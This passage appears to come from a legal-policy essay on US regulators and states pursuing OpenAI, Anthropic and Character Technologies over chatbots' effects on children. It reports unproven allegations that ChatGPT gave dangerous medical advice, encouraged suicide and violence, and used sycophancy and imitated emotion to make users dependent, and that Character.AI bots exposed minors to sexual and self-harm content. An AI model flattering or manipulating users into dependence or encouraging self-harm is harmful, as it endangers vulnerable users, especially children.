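In September 2025, without waiting for the new laws, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how they test for harm and how they make money from users' engagement. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

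The subpoenas that the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026 are closer to a prosecution, since the agency uses them to gather evidence for possible lawsuits. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The reported subjects did not include advertising to children, though the limit that Congress set in 1980 would not stop the FTC from suing a single company over it.

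New York and California lead a group of states investigating OpenAI. New York's subpoena covers the company's advertising practices, its methods of keeping users engaged and its dealings with minors (ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*).

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the eight complaints. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. The states cite dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that it manipulates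 users and makes them dependent.

The states' last charge is that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This resembles the old argument against host-selling. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that states should make policy for the whole industry.

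Kentucky's earlier suit against Character Technologies is even closer to the television cases. The state alleges that the company enticed children with chatbots modelled on characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and exposed minors to sexual content and material about self-harm (Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky v. Character.AI* (2026)). The state seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation. No court has ruled on these allegations or on those against OpenAI.

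Suing a company over false promises lets a court punish it without deciding whether a chatbot's own words are speech. A company's claim that its product is safe for children is ordinary commercial speech, and if the claim is misleading, it fails the first step of *Central Hudson*. But a company could comply by promising less. The eight states are also asking for court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). If those safeguards restrict what ChatGPT may say to a teenager, OpenAI can raise the free-speech question.
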